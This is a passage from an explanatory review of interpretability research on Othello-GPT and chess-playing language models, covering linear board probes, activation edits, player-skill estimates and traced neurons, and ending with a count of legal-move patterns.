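Both equations need to hold only approximately. The edits support the weaker condition, with the set of legal moves as the relevant aspect, but the fifth step requires near-completeness. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg do not claim near-completeness for Othello-GPT. They write that the network also uses "a variety of brittle heuristics" despite its internal world model, and that in such cases the world model only partly explains the behaviour.

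Baldwin came closer to testing completeness by replacing the entire residual stream at the latest position instead of nudging the activations. The replacement was a set of 512 numbers encoding a board from a different game, found by working backwards through the linear probe. This discards everything at that position that the board probe does not capture. Over roughly 28,000 replacements, the edit worked best at layers 4 and 5, although the probes were most accurate at layer 6. In the example shown, the network still clearly separated the new board's legal moves from the illegal ones, though its probabilities were less even than usual.

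So in the middle layers, the board is nearly enough by itself to produce the legal moves. But the later layers could still read from earlier positions in the sequence, which held the original game. And even if the board is enough to produce the moves, the model may not use it to produce them in an ordinary run. The edits also don't show how the later layers get from a board to moves, since a general rule, a large lookup table and hundreds of local rules could all respond to an edit in the same way.

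### Legal moves that come before the board

Nanda and colleagues found evidence against the fifth step in their own network. If the network first works out the board and then reads off the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. To check this, they applied their probes after each layer and noted the first layer at which all 64 squares were right. They also applied the network's final map after each layer and noted the first layer at which the top N moves were all legal.

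Early in the game, the board was usually correct in an earlier layer than the legal moves. From about move 30, the order was often reversed, and this became more common as the game went on. In a growing share of positions, the probes found no completely correct board at any layer, although the network still predicted legal moves.

Their explanation, the multiple-circuits hypothesis, is that Othello-GPT has more than one way of finding legal moves. One circuit uses the model's board representation, while others may use shortcuts that work well late in the game, when few squares are empty and a large share of them are legal. A shortcut might combine whether a square is empty with something simple about its surroundings, such as being at the edge or next to the player's own discs. In the extreme case where every empty square is legal, the model only needs to know which squares are empty and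 doesn't have to work out which discs have been flipped.

Hazineh and colleagues reached a similar view from different evidence. Their edits, each to a single layer, worked best early in the game. The researchers suggest that the network may rely on surface statistics late in the game.

The board still matters late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited 1,000 positions from after move 30, errors fell from 1.988 to 0.112, almost as large a proportional drop as over the whole game. Hazineh and colleagues found a weaker late-game effect, possibly because they edited one layer instead of all of them. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simple circuits in the early layers may make an initial prediction, which later layers refine using the board. Their edits can't confirm this because they changed every layer. Also, a shortcut that checks for the player's own discs nearby would probably read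 the same "mine" directions as the full board circuit, so an edit would affect both.

### Is the whole board necessary?

A simpler explanation for why moves can come first is that the network doesn't need every square. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines running out from one square, so a mistake in a distant corner may make no difference. The comparison also favors the moves. The board counts as correct only when all 64 squares are right, while the moves count as correct when the top N are right, and N is often small late in the game. Even the best linear probes sometimes misread a square. If this explanation is right, there could be just one circuit, which works out the squares it needs, uses them, and fills in the others later or not at all.

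Nanda and colleagues considered this possibility and repeated the comparison with two looser standards. The first required the network to have 90% of the board right, or about 58 squares. This doesn't settle the matter, because the few squares that affect the legal moves could be among the first that the network gets right. The second standard, which is more relevant, required the network to have the "minimum set", the squares that make each legal move playable. Under both standards, the moves still sometimes came before the board in end games.

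This makes it harder to explain the result by irrelevant squares alone, but two problems remain. First, the probes become less accurate late in the game. If the network represents some squares in a way the probes miss, the board will seem to form in a later layer than it does. Second, when most of the empty squares are legal, an early layer can get the top N right partly by luck. If nine squares are empty and eight are legal, a network that represented only which squares were empty would pick all eight correctly one time in nine.

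The order in which answers become readable is also only a correlation, like a probe's accuracy. To establish a second circuit, researchers would have to find its components, or disable the board representation and show that the network still predicts legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* offers some related evidence. When neurons that respond to a particular pattern of discs were switched off, the moves that pattern makes legal often kept much of their probability. The paper suggests that the network has other prediction mechanisms that the study did not find, though these might also read the board representation.

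## Chess models trained on game text: board, player skill and move choice

Most of the evidence that Othello-GPT uses an internal representation of the board comes from the version trained on random legal games. Networks trained on records of human chess games are a harder test. Chess has six kinds of piece that each move differently, and the players were trying to win, so the next move depends on judgement as well as the rules.

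### Testing a chess model from the outside

In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) found a way to test, without looking at a network's activations, whether it keeps track of the board. They wrote each move as a starting square and a destination, so a bishop's move from f1 to b5 becomes the two tokens f1 and b5. This notation doesn't name the piece, so to predict a legal destination after f1, the network has to take account of which piece is on f1 and what is in its way.

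In one example, the network receives the moves 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 h6 and then the token f1, where White has a bishop. The bishop can move to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the network predicts g1, it may be representing the wrong kind of piece on f1, because bishops don't move sideways. If it predicts g2, its representation of the board may be missing White's pawn on that square.

The main network had 12 layers and about 85 million parameters, and was trained on 200,000 games. Toshniwal and colleagues tested it on 1,000 positions, each at least 51 moves into a game. Given the starting square of the piece that the player actually moved, it predicted a legal destination 97.7% of the time. Given the square of another movable piece in the same positions, it did so 91.9% of the time. Many of these other pieces had legal moves but no sensible ones, and they were more often kings than the pieces actually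 moved. The test therefore measures both board tracking and the ability to predict plausible moves.

A network trained on 15,000 games picked a destination that the piece could never reach, given how it moves, in 168 of the 1,000 cases. With 200,000 games, this happened once. Moves through an obstructing piece fell from 48 to 10, and moves that left the player's own king in check fell from 40 to 12. These last two kinds of error, which depend on several pieces at once, declined more slowly as the training data grew.

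### Larger networks trained on human games

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks and examined their activations. The smaller has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, the same size as Othello-GPT, and the larger has 16 layers and 50 million parameters. Both read games in standard chess notation (e.g. 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3) and predict the next character. "Nf3" gives the piece and the destination but not the starting square, so the network has to work out which knight can get to f3.

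The training set was 16 million human games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many as in the human Othello dataset. Karvonen suspected that earlier attempts on the Othello network trained on human games had gone badly because there were too few games.

The smaller chess network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. Against the weakest setting of Stockfish 16, a chess engine, they scored 46% and 64%, counting a draw as half a win. That setting is rated roughly 1300 on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength. All 100 games that Karvonen sampled had diverged from every game in the training set by the tenth turn, so the networks were not simply repeating memorized games.

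### Reading the chess board

Karvonen trained a linear probe for each square to classify it as one of 13 possibilities: empty, or one of six kinds of piece in either colour. Following the mine/yours finding in Othello, he trained one set of probes for White's moves and another for Black's.

The best probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly for the larger network and 99.1% for the smaller, an average of 0.26 and 0.58 wrong squares per board. Probes on untrained networks reached about 75%, presumably because many squares are empty and many pieces stay on their starting squares. The gap was wider for individual pieces such as bishops and knights, with F1 scores around 0.5 for the untrained networks and above 0.98 for the trained ones.

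So a model can develop a linearly readable board without training on random games. Board-reading accuracy peaked at layer 6 of 8 in the smaller network but not until layer 12 of 16 in the larger one. Karvonen notes that one might have expected the deeper network to compute the board state as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

### Erasing a piece

Karvonen tested whether the networks use their representation of the board. He had a network predict a move and noted which piece moved, such as a pawn on c2. He then edited the activations as in the Othello experiments, by subtracting the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2", and sampled five new moves. The table gives the percentage of moves, over 5,000 positions, that were legal on the real board and the percentage that were legal on the board without the piece.

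| Network | Legal on the real board | Legal with the piece removed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, no edit | 99.8 | 41.0 |
| 8 layers, edited | 81.8 | 90.4 |
| 16 layers, no edit | 99.9 | 40.5 |
| 16 layers, edited | 85.4 | 92.0 |

The real-board column is evidence that the edit changes something like a board, rather than merely suppressing moves from c2. After the edit, 92.0% of the larger network's moves were legal with the piece removed but only 85.4% were legal on the real board, so at least 6.6% of its moves were legal only because the piece was gone. An example would be a queen moving to the square that the pawn had occupied. The unedited network almost never made such moves.

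The edits are less clean than those in Othello. Erasing the c2 pawn also made the other pawns less distinct in the probe's output. When Karvonen tried a range of edit strengths for each position, at least one produced legal moves in about 98% of positions, but no single strength used for all positions did as well.

Single-layer edits to the smaller network worked best at the fifth layer, where 85.5% of moves were legal on the edited board. Editing the last layer gave 42.5%, close to the 41.0% without an edit. As in Othello, the edit has to come early enough for later layers to use it.

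*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, 2026) repeated the experiment with a better control, using a 12-layer network trained on 94 million Lichess games. Erasing the piece that the network was about to move raised the probability it gave to legal continuations on the edited board from 41.0% to 88.8%. A push in the probe's direction left the top prediction unchanged in only 0.05% of cases, compared with 98.75% for a random push of the same size, so the effect depends on the direction of the push and not just its size.

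In one example from Davis and Sukthankar's *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2025), the network put 76.4% of its probability on moving White's e4 pawn. After they edited the latent representation to erase that pawn, the network put 39% on moving the d2 pawn and 30% on moving the g1 knight. These are sensible moves, but they may have already been the next most likely ones before the edit, so the example doesn't show that the network evaluated the new position.

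### Illegal moves despite a correct board

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, dispute the claim that such networks use the board. They trained 24 chess networks, using six sets of games and four training methods, and played White against each. At every turn, their strongest attack chose the legal move after which the network gave the most probability to an illegal reply.

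All 24 networks eventually made illegal moves. One of them, trained on Lichess games that Karvonen had also used, made legal moves more than 99.7% of the time on ordinary test games, but the attack forced an illegal move in about 39% of games that started from familiar openings. When games opened with 60 random moves, 30 by each player, the attack succeeded in 86% of them.

Balogh and Jelasity also chose moves to make a linear board probe as wrong as possible. If the network relied on the board that the probe reads, this should have led to many illegal moves, but the attack was fairly weak. When the Lichess network did make an illegal move under this attack, the move was legal on the probe's board only 19% of the time. In the other cases, the move was illegal on the probe's board too. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board has no causal role in the predictions of most of their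 models.

That conclusion is too broad for the evidence. Their probes read the last layer, after which only the final map to the logits remains. Karvonen's edits had almost no effect there either, though they worked well in the middle of the network. A board representation in the last layer could be left over from earlier layers that had already used it. But the illegal moves are evidence against the stronger claim that the represented board alone determines which moves the network treats as legal.

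### Why the board cannot determine the prediction

To predict human chess moves well, a network needs to represent more than where the pieces are. It needs some of the game's history, because a player may castle only if the king and rook have not moved, and may capture a pawn en passant only immediately after it has advanced two squares. More importantly, it needs information about the player's skill, because people of different strengths choose different moves in the same position.

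Let s stand for the skill of the player to move. If the position and the player's skill are all that matter, the best prediction is

P(move | game so far) = Σₛ P(s | game so far) × P(move | position, s)

The first factor estimates the player's skill from the moves played so far. The second is how often players of that skill choose the move in this position. In random games, the second factor is the same for every skill level s. Because the skill estimates sum to 1, they drop out, leaving P(move | position), so the Othello-GPT trained on random games can predict moves without representing skill.

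Here is an example with two games that reach exactly the same position:

- 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 Nd4
- 1.e4 e6 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Be2 e5 4.Bc4 Nd4

In the second game each player wasted a move. Black's pawn reached e5 in two moves instead of one, and White's bishop stopped at e2 on its way to c4. White is now to move. Taking the apparently free pawn on e5 with the knight usually loses material, because Black's queen comes to g5 and attacks both the knight and the pawn on g2. White can safely exchange knights on d4 instead.

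Suppose that weak players take the pawn 60% of the time and exchange knights 20% of the time, while strong players take the pawn 10% of the time and exchange 60% of the time. Suppose also that the first game suggests a 30% chance that White is weak, and the second, with its wasted moves, an 80% chance. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Game | Takes the pawn | Exchanges knights |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25% | 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 60% = 48% |
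| Second | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% | 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28% |

The most likely move differs even though the position is identical. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) likewise argues that a model that gives one move per position cannot closely match human players at every level.

The board could still be causally complete, in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's sense, for the set of legal moves, but not for the full prediction of a network that also uses player skill.

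Davis and colleagues report that their network's activations were more alike when different move orders led to the same position than when the positions differed, especially in deeper layers. This is compatible with a network estimating player skill, because similar activations can still differ in a way that encodes the estimate. Move orders that lead to the same position also tend to share most of their moves, which would make the activations similar anyway.

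### Reading and changing player skill

Karvonen tested whether his networks estimate player skill. His first probe predicted White's Elo rating between turns 25 and 35 with an average error of 150 points. This was limited evidence, because most players in the dataset were rated between 1550 and 1900, and a probe on an untrained network was off by only 215 points. He therefore trained another probe to separate players below 1550 from players above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time for the larger network and 88.6% for the smaller, compared with about 70% for untrained networks.

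To change the estimate, Karvonen subtracted the average activations over 2,000 games by weak players from the average over 2,000 games by strong players, and used the difference as a "skill" direction. He added this direction to make a network play better or subtracted it to make the network play worse, while checking that at least 98% of moves stayed legal. Each network then played 5,000 games against Stockfish from the normal starting position and 5,000 from positions reached by 20 random moves. The table gives the scores in percent.

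| Network and start | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

The skill edit helped only a little in games from the normal start. After 20 random moves, it doubled the smaller network's score and raised the larger one's by a factor of 2.6. Karvonen's explanation is that random moves look like the work of weak players, so the network predicts more weak moves. In support of this, the skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. If so, the networks played poorly after random openings partly because they were imitating weak players, and the edit recovered ability they already had.

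The experiment shows that the direction affects playing strength, but not exactly what it represents. Games by strong and weak players differ in many ways, including the positions they lead to, and the average difference includes all of them.

Karvonen suggests that the network computes the board state and a range of possible moves while separately estimating player skill, and that the skill estimate then influences the choice of move in the last layers. In support, he found that probes read skill most accurately at the final layer and the board somewhat earlier. This is weak evidence because skill probes on untrained networks also became more accurate with depth, which he could not explain.

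### One position at different ratings

In a network trained on game text, it is hard to change the players' apparent skill without changing the moves. Maia-2, a network that predicts human moves, avoids this problem by taking the position and the players' ratings as separate inputs. Because it is given the board, it isn't evidence that networks can work out a board from text, but it can be used to test directly whether the board alone determines the move.

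In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) kept Maia-2's weights and the position fixed and changed only the rating. They collected over a million positions where Maia-2's top move was a blunder at the lowest rating and the engine's best move at higher ones. In this set, Maia-2 found the best move 14.4% of the time at ratings below 1200 and 89.4% at ratings from 1800 to 1999. They selected the positions for this pattern, so the figures don't show how common it is.

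The model still encoded the relevant information at low rating settings. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate on average, and this barely changed with the rating. Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the last linear map, from activations to moves, with a separate map for each of 71 concepts. Best-move accuracy at the lowest ratings rose to 82.8%. When they trained the maps only on activations from the highest rating, accuracy at the lowest ratings still rose to 80.0%.

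A researcher can read the position and its threats from Maia-2's activations without knowing which move the model will predict. The retrained maps don't show how the original network selects moves. Each map was specialised, and the maps mostly did worse than the original network on positions involving other concepts.

### The missing account of move choice

Karvonen's experiments show that the board and an estimate of player skill influence the predicted move. They don't identify the attention heads or neurons that combine the two, or any circuits for evaluating a position, comparing candidate moves or selecting one. A change in win rate doesn't show how the network selects moves, because it would look the same whether the network calculated the consequences of its moves or reproduced what strong players tend to do in similar positions.

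In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar studied the chess network that Toshniwal and colleagues had trained, averaging the attention of each of its 144 heads over 1,000 games. Thirty-seven heads fell into four regular patterns. In the most common pattern, 20 heads attended to the past moves of one player. Other heads attended only to earlier starting squares or only to earlier destinations. Nearly all of these heads were in the first nine layers.

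Davis and Sukthankar also applied the network's final map after each layer, as Nanda and colleagues did for Othello-GPT. Plausible moves appeared early, and by layer 9 the scores were very close to the final ones, with a median cosine similarity of 92%. But the single preferred move typically emerged only in the last three layers. Davis and Sukthankar call the function of the last five layers inconclusive and suggest that these layers may handle long-term strategy.

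Davis and Sukthankar describe where information flows but do not identify a circuit. They did not disable or edit any heads, so they could not show that a given pattern contributes to the choice of move, and they chose not to study how the network represents the board. Averaging over games also hides how a head responds to a particular position. They used only the first ten moves of each game, five by each player, where a network could do well by remembering common openings.

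## How Othello-GPT works out the board

In Othello-GPT, unlike in the chess networks, researchers have traced some of the heads and neurons that turn a list of moves into a board. They understand how the network works out which squares are occupied much better than how it works out which discs are flipped.

### Why the network can't update the board move by move

With only eight layers, Othello-GPT can't work through a full game by updating the board after every move:

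b(t) = update(b(t − 1), m(t))

Here b(t) is the board after move t and m(t) is the move itself.

Suppose the fifth layer contained a "flip calculator", a component that works out which discs a move flips on a given board. To find the flips at move 20, it would need the board after move 19, which depends on the flips it found at move 19. But the fifth layer processes both moves at the same time. Its result for move 19 isn't available until the sixth layer, and the network can't send it back to the fifth.

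At the fifth layer that Nanda and colleagues measured, linear probes already read 99% of squares correctly, averaged over whole games. This rules out a design in which every layer has a copy of the flip calculator and each copy handles one more move, because even the eighth copy would get the board right only through the eighth move.

The first two moves in the Federation's sample game both flip D4. A program would compute the first flip before the second, but Othello-GPT has to work on both at once.

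What a layer can use is an unfinished version of the earlier boards:

estimate of b(t) after layer n + 1 = function of the estimates of b(1), …, b(t) after layer n

These estimates may be wrong, and later layers can improve them. The constraint rules out any procedure in which one component needs finished boards as input, but it allows many others, including fairly compact ones. Probes read the "flipped" feature more accurately from layer to layer, which fits gradual improvement better than a single step that computes all the flips.

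### Which squares are empty

Empty squares are the easiest to identify, because the network only has to check which squares appear in the move list. The latest move is already in the residual stream at the current position, but attention has to retrieve the earlier ones.

Nanda and colleagues found this step in the weights of the first layer. An attention head multiplies what it reads by two fixed matrices, V and O, before adding the result to the stream at a later position. For a move such as A4, one can therefore calculate what head h would write there:

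PLAYED(A4) = Emb(A4) · V · O

where Emb(A4) is the vector that the network looks up for the token A4. If the head marks A4 as occupied, this vector should point away from the linear probe's direction for "A4 is empty". They took the strongest match among the eight heads for each square, and the average cosine similarity over the 60 squares was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions.

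The activations are consistent with the weights. Before the first attention step, the stream at each position holds only the latest move and its place in the sequence. A probe distinguishes empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before that step and 98.9% immediately after it. Nanda and colleagues also took 4,569 partial games that included A4, replaced A4 with another move while keeping the games legal, and compared the outputs of the first-layer heads. Different heads signalled that A4 was occupied depending on which player had moved there.

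An accuracy of 98.9% still leaves about 0.7 wrong squares per board. One source of error is probably the square of the latest move, which the network handles by another route. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note on the same network, traces this route to the first layer's MLP, which runs after the attention step. For each of the 60 playable squares, the MLP has a "move detector" neuron that fires only when the latest move is to that square. For example, when the neuron for B3, number 1442, fires, it pushes the stream strongly away from "B3 is empty". Almost all of these neurons' activation comes from the move's token vector, and little comes from attention.

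The third head in the first layer copies the move played one turn before the latest, and the fourth copies the one before that. The researcher checked the third head by hand in about 20 games and the fourth in several. In the note, the researcher also conjectures, based on the heads' weights and attention patterns, that other first-layer heads copy older moves.

Unlike the work above, Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed activations to see how the moves changed. The network was smaller, with six layers and a 6 × 6 board. Zhang replaced an MLP with a transcoder, which imitates the MLP's output using a few interpretable features at a time. One first-layer feature stayed active until square 19 appeared in the move list. Switching it off at a single step cut the probability of a move to square 19 from 40.5% to 21.4%.

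In another test, Zhang swapped the activations of two features, so that the first layer represented the latest move as square 18 instead of square 32. The probability assigned to moves legal only after a move to 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%, and the probability assigned to moves legal only after a move to 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%. The network therefore uses its record of past moves. However, Zhang made all of the interventions in one game, and the network is not the original Othello-GPT.

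### Separate heads for each player's moves

Nanda and colleagues noticed that some heads attend to every second move, so each covers one player's moves. In the first layer, heads 1, 3 and 8 follow one player and heads 4 and 7 follow the other. The attention patterns in *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* show the same two groups, with heads 1, 3 and 8 looking an odd number of moves back from the latest move and heads 4 and 7 an even number.

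The latest move always belongs to the opponent of the player about to move. Unless someone has forfeited a turn, moves an even number of steps back are therefore the opponent's too, and moves an odd number of steps back are the current player's own. (Nanda and colleagues label the two groups the other way round, apparently because they took the viewpoint of the player who had just moved.)

This division would give the network a reasonable first estimate of who owns each disc. Unless later moves flipped it, a disc is "mine" if the current player placed it and "yours" if the opponent did. Garg's classifiers, which were given who had placed each disc but no information about flips, reached about 80% accuracy. The network plausibly uses the heads to make this estimate, but the attention patterns alone don't establish that it does.

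Hazineh and colleagues found the same two kinds of head in a one-layer network, so these heads don't depend on a deep network. In a sample game, early-layer heads in their eight-layer network attended to moves from the whole game, while heads in later layers attended only to the most recent ones. Perhaps the early layers collect the moves and the later ones deal mainly with recent changes, but one game is weak evidence for that.

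### One rule for disc ownership

*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a companion to the note on blank squares, uses one example to trace, down to single neurons, how the network computes whose disc is on a square. The example is C4 at the sixth move, A4, of the first of 50 test games. After the first layer, the probe gives C4 roughly equal chances of being "mine" and "yours". After the second layer, it correctly classifies C4 as "yours".

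Because the probe is linear, this reading is the sum of the contributions of all components. The second layer's attention heads pushed C4 towards "mine" by 0.19, and its MLP pushed C4 away from "mine" by 0.77. Neuron 421, usually called L1N421 because researchers count layers from 0, supplied about 37% of the change. Its output weights push B4, C4 and D4 away from "mine". Its main input is a signal that the latest move is A4, which comes from the token vector and from the first layer's move detector for A4.

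At first this looked like a very simple rule, in which a move to A4 makes the neighbouring discs "yours". But the neuron stayed silent in six of the 50 games, and those were exactly the six in which B4 or C4 was still empty when a player moved to A4. The revised rule is:

If the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

The rule is a sensible guess. A4 is on the edge of the board, and the other three squares lie in a straight line from it towards the centre. A move to A4 often flips discs along that line, and flipped discs belong to the player who has just moved, so they are "yours" to the player who moves next. The rule doesn't include a check that D4 is occupied because D4 is one of the four central squares, which are occupied from the start of the game.

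The note also explains how neuron 421 depends on whether B4 has been played. Neuron 377, in the first layer, fires when the latest move is A4 and B4 has not been played earlier in the game, and it inhibits neuron 421. If B4 is in the move list, three first-layer heads (2, 5 and 6, which Nanda and colleagues assign to neither player) send neuron 377 a strong negative signal from B4's position in the list. Neuron 377 then does not fire, so neuron 421 can.

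The table compares the input to neuron 421 in two games, one where B4 was occupied and one where it was empty. The rows show where the signal comes from.

| Source of the input | B4 occupied | B4 empty |
|---|---|---|
| Token vector for A4 | 1.00 | 1.16 |
| First-layer attention | 1.50 | 0.20 |
| First-layer MLP | 1.12 | −0.58 |
| Total | 3.62 | 0.79 |

The MLP row, which includes neuron 377, shows the largest drop, but the direct input from attention falls by nearly as much. The note does not interpret that input or trace how the network checks C4, so even this small rule is only partly explained.

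### When the rule is wrong

The rule checks whether B4 and C4 are occupied, but not whose discs are on them. In 37 of the 44 test games in which neuron 421 fired, both discs belonged to the player who had just moved. In the other seven, at least one belonged to the player about to move ("mine"), and the neuron pushed the model's representation of it in the wrong direction.

This happens in a simple position made up for illustration. White has just moved to A4. Black discs are on B4, C4, D4 and E4, and F4 is empty. The move was legal because a black disc on B5 lay diagonally between A4 and a white disc on C6. It flipped B5 but not the four black discs in the line from A4, because no white disc closes that line at the other end. Black moves next, so B4, C4 and D4 are "mine", but neuron 421 pushes all three towards "yours".

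C4 was "mine" in all seven test games where the rule failed. The next table shows the probe's reading of C4 after each of the first five layers. A reading counts as "mine" or "yours" if the probe gives that label a probability above 80%, and as unclear otherwise. A dash means the note gives no reading.

| Move number of A4 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
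| 12 | unclear | unclear | unclear | mine | – |
| 26 | – | – | yours | unclear | mine |
| 36 | – | yours | unclear | mine | – |
| 41 | unclear | mine | – | – | – |
| 51 | – | – | yours | unclear | mine |
| 55 | unclear | unclear | unclear | mine | – |
| 58 | yours | unclear | unclear | mine | – |

The network had the right answer by the fifth layer in every game. In three of the games, the reading went from a wrong "yours" in the second or third layer to unclear and then to "mine", as one would expect if later components were outweighing an earlier error.

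But neuron 421 can't be responsible for the whole pattern. When A4 was the 58th move, the probe already read C4 as "yours" after the first layer, before the neuron had fired. When A4 was the 41st move, the reading was correct right after the second layer, although the neuron had just pushed it the wrong way. Other components evidently affect the reading of C4 too, and the note does not identify the ones that correct the error. It also reports no ablation of neuron 421, which would have shown whether the reading settles sooner without it.

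Readings for other squares also rise and fall repeatedly over the first five layers. A bag of heuristics would produce this pattern. It consists of many separate local rules, each often but not always right, whose outputs are added up. Some rules would favor the wrong owner, so the reading would swing until the correct rules outweighed them. But a network that made rough estimates of the board and refined them by some more general method might show similar swings. The swings are therefore evidence against a single clean computation of each square, but they don't establish what the network does instead.

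*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* conjectures that the A4 rule is one of very many such rules. The direct evidence is small. About 60% of the neuron's activation came from the signal for A4, and the neuron supplied 37% of the change in C4's reading, so the traced path explains

0.60 × 0.37 ≈ 22%

of the change in one square at one move. Two other neurons supplied another 30%, and they also push several discs in the same line towards "yours", which suggests that the network has several overlapping rules for this line. The A4 rule does not carry over to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, so other lines would need neurons of their own. Whether a large collection of such rules would count as an algorithm is a separate question.

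### Copying each square's colour from earlier moves

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) proposes a circuit that reuses the boards the network has partly computed for earlier moves. In this circuit, attention heads copy the colour of each square from earlier positions in the game. The circuit fits the depth constraint because the heads copy whatever the previous layers have worked out so far, rather than a finished board.

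With mine/yours coding, the network can't copy the labels unchanged. Write +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". Suppose that a head looks k moves back, that no one has forfeited a turn since, and that the disc has flipped f times in between. Then

label now = (−1)^(k + f) × label k moves ago

If the disc has not flipped, its label stays the same when k is even and reverses when k is odd. A head that attends only to every second move can therefore treat everything it copies the same way. This lets attention account for k, but something else has to account for f.

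*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* is one source of support for the copying idea.

This 2024 paper traces how attention combines the board computed earlier with the changes made by the latest move. It does this for a single position, eight moves into a game, and does not claim to explain the network in general.

Maar tested a theory about the MLP layers' role in flips. It starts from a set of rules that each specify a direction and a number of discs, n. A rule is true if, going in that direction from the latest move, there are n discs labelled "mine" and then one labelled "yours". The latest move has flanked those n discs, so their labels should change to "yours". For example, if White has just played A4, and there are black discs on B4 and C4 and a white disc on D4, the two-disc rule is true in that direction, so B4 and C4 should flip.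 Unlike the earlier A4 rule, these rules depend on who owns the discs, so with correct labels they would never misfire.

If single neurons carried out these rules, some neurons should be much more active when a particular rule is true. Maar compared neurons' average activations when a rule was true and when it was false. The network's activation function, GELU, never outputs less than about −0.17, so a neuron whose average rises by more than 0.17 when a rule is true must have a positive average in those cases. Such a neuron is a candidate for carrying out the rule.

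Maar rejected this theory of flipping. He considers the result mild evidence against the view that single neurons implement the network's rules, since his theory was a natural version of that view. The evidence is only mild because other rules remain possible. The network might spread each rule over many neurons, or it might use cruder rules like the one for A4, which doesn't depend on ownership.

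Some individual neurons respond to particular flips. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* identified the four neurons whose firing best matched whether the latest move had flipped G2. Two of them pushed G2 towards "yours", as a flipping neuron should, but the other two had different functions related to G2. So a neuron that fires when a square is flipped doesn't necessarily perform the flip. The paper also found that neurons with simple rules are concentrated in the sixth and seventh layers, while the first five appear to build the board in a more distributed way.

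The account of the smaller network does not fully explain flips either. Most of the transcoder features that Zhang could not explain in its fifth layer appeared to compute the directions and positions of flips.

### What is known, conjectured and unknown

| Part of the computation | Known | Conjectured or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Marking the latest move's square as occupied | The token vector and one first-layer neuron per square do this | Why the network uses both |
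| Marking earlier moves' squares as occupied | First-layer heads carry the information; researchers have traced two heads in detail | That other heads do the same for older moves |
| Keeping the two players' moves apart | Some heads attend to only one player's moves | That the network uses them for a first guess at ownership |
| Updating ownership along a line | One neuron follows the A4 rule in 50 test games, and its check on B4 is traced | How it checks C4, and whether thousands of similar rules do most of the work |
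| Carrying ownership forward | Maar has proposed a copying circuit | How much of the board depends on it |
| Flipping discs | Probes can read which discs flipped, and some neurons respond to particular flips | The general mechanism; Maar rejected his own theory of it |
| Correcting mistakes | Wrong readings usually disappear by the fifth layer | Which components correct them |

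## How Othello-GPT gets from the board to legal moves

Researchers know more about how Othello-GPT gets from the board to the legal moves than about how it computes the board. Finding the legal moves is the simpler task, because the network no longer has to track which discs have flipped during the game. The neurons that matter most for this task are in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers. The two tasks overlap, because the network mostly finishes computing the board around the sixth layer, but even the early layers contain some information about which moves are legal.

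### The rule as a list of 1,036 patterns

A move is legal if at least one line starting at its square has this form:

empty square → n of the opponent's discs (n ≥ 1) → one of the player's own discs

Each choice of square, direction and n gives one pattern, a short line of squares with specified contents. For example, after Black opens with C4, White can play C3 because C3 is empty, D4 is "yours" and E5 is "mine", which is a diagonal pattern with n = 1. There are finitely many patterns, so the whole rule can be written as a list of patterns, and a move is legal if any pattern that starts at its square is on the board.

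A pattern with n opposing discs covers n + 2 squares, so it fits into a line of eight squares in 7 − n places. There are 16 rows and columns, and the pattern can run in either direction along each, which gives

16 × 2 × (7 − n) = 32(7 − n)

patterns. A diagonal pattern spans a box of n + 2 by n + 2 squares, which fits on the board in (7 − n)² places. Each box has two diagonals, and the pattern can again run either way, which gives 4(7 − n)².

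| Opposing discs (n) | Rows and columns | Diagonals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 192 | 144 | 336 |
| 2 | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| 3 | 128 | 64 | 192 |
| 4 | 96 | 36 | 132 |
| 5 | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| 6 | 32 | 4 | 36 |
| All | 672 | 364 | 1,036 |

This count includes 76 patterns that can never occur because they start at the four centre squares, which are never empty. From D4, five of the eight directions have three squares before the edge of the board and the other three have four. A direction with d squares allows d − 1 patterns, so D4 has 5 × 2 + 3 × 3 = 19, and each of the other centre squares has the same number by symmetry. Excluding these patterns leaves 960 for the 60 playable squares, between 15 and 18 for each.

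The fifth, sixth and seventh layers have 6,144 MLP neurons between them, so the network has room for several neurons per pattern.

### Neurons that detect patterns

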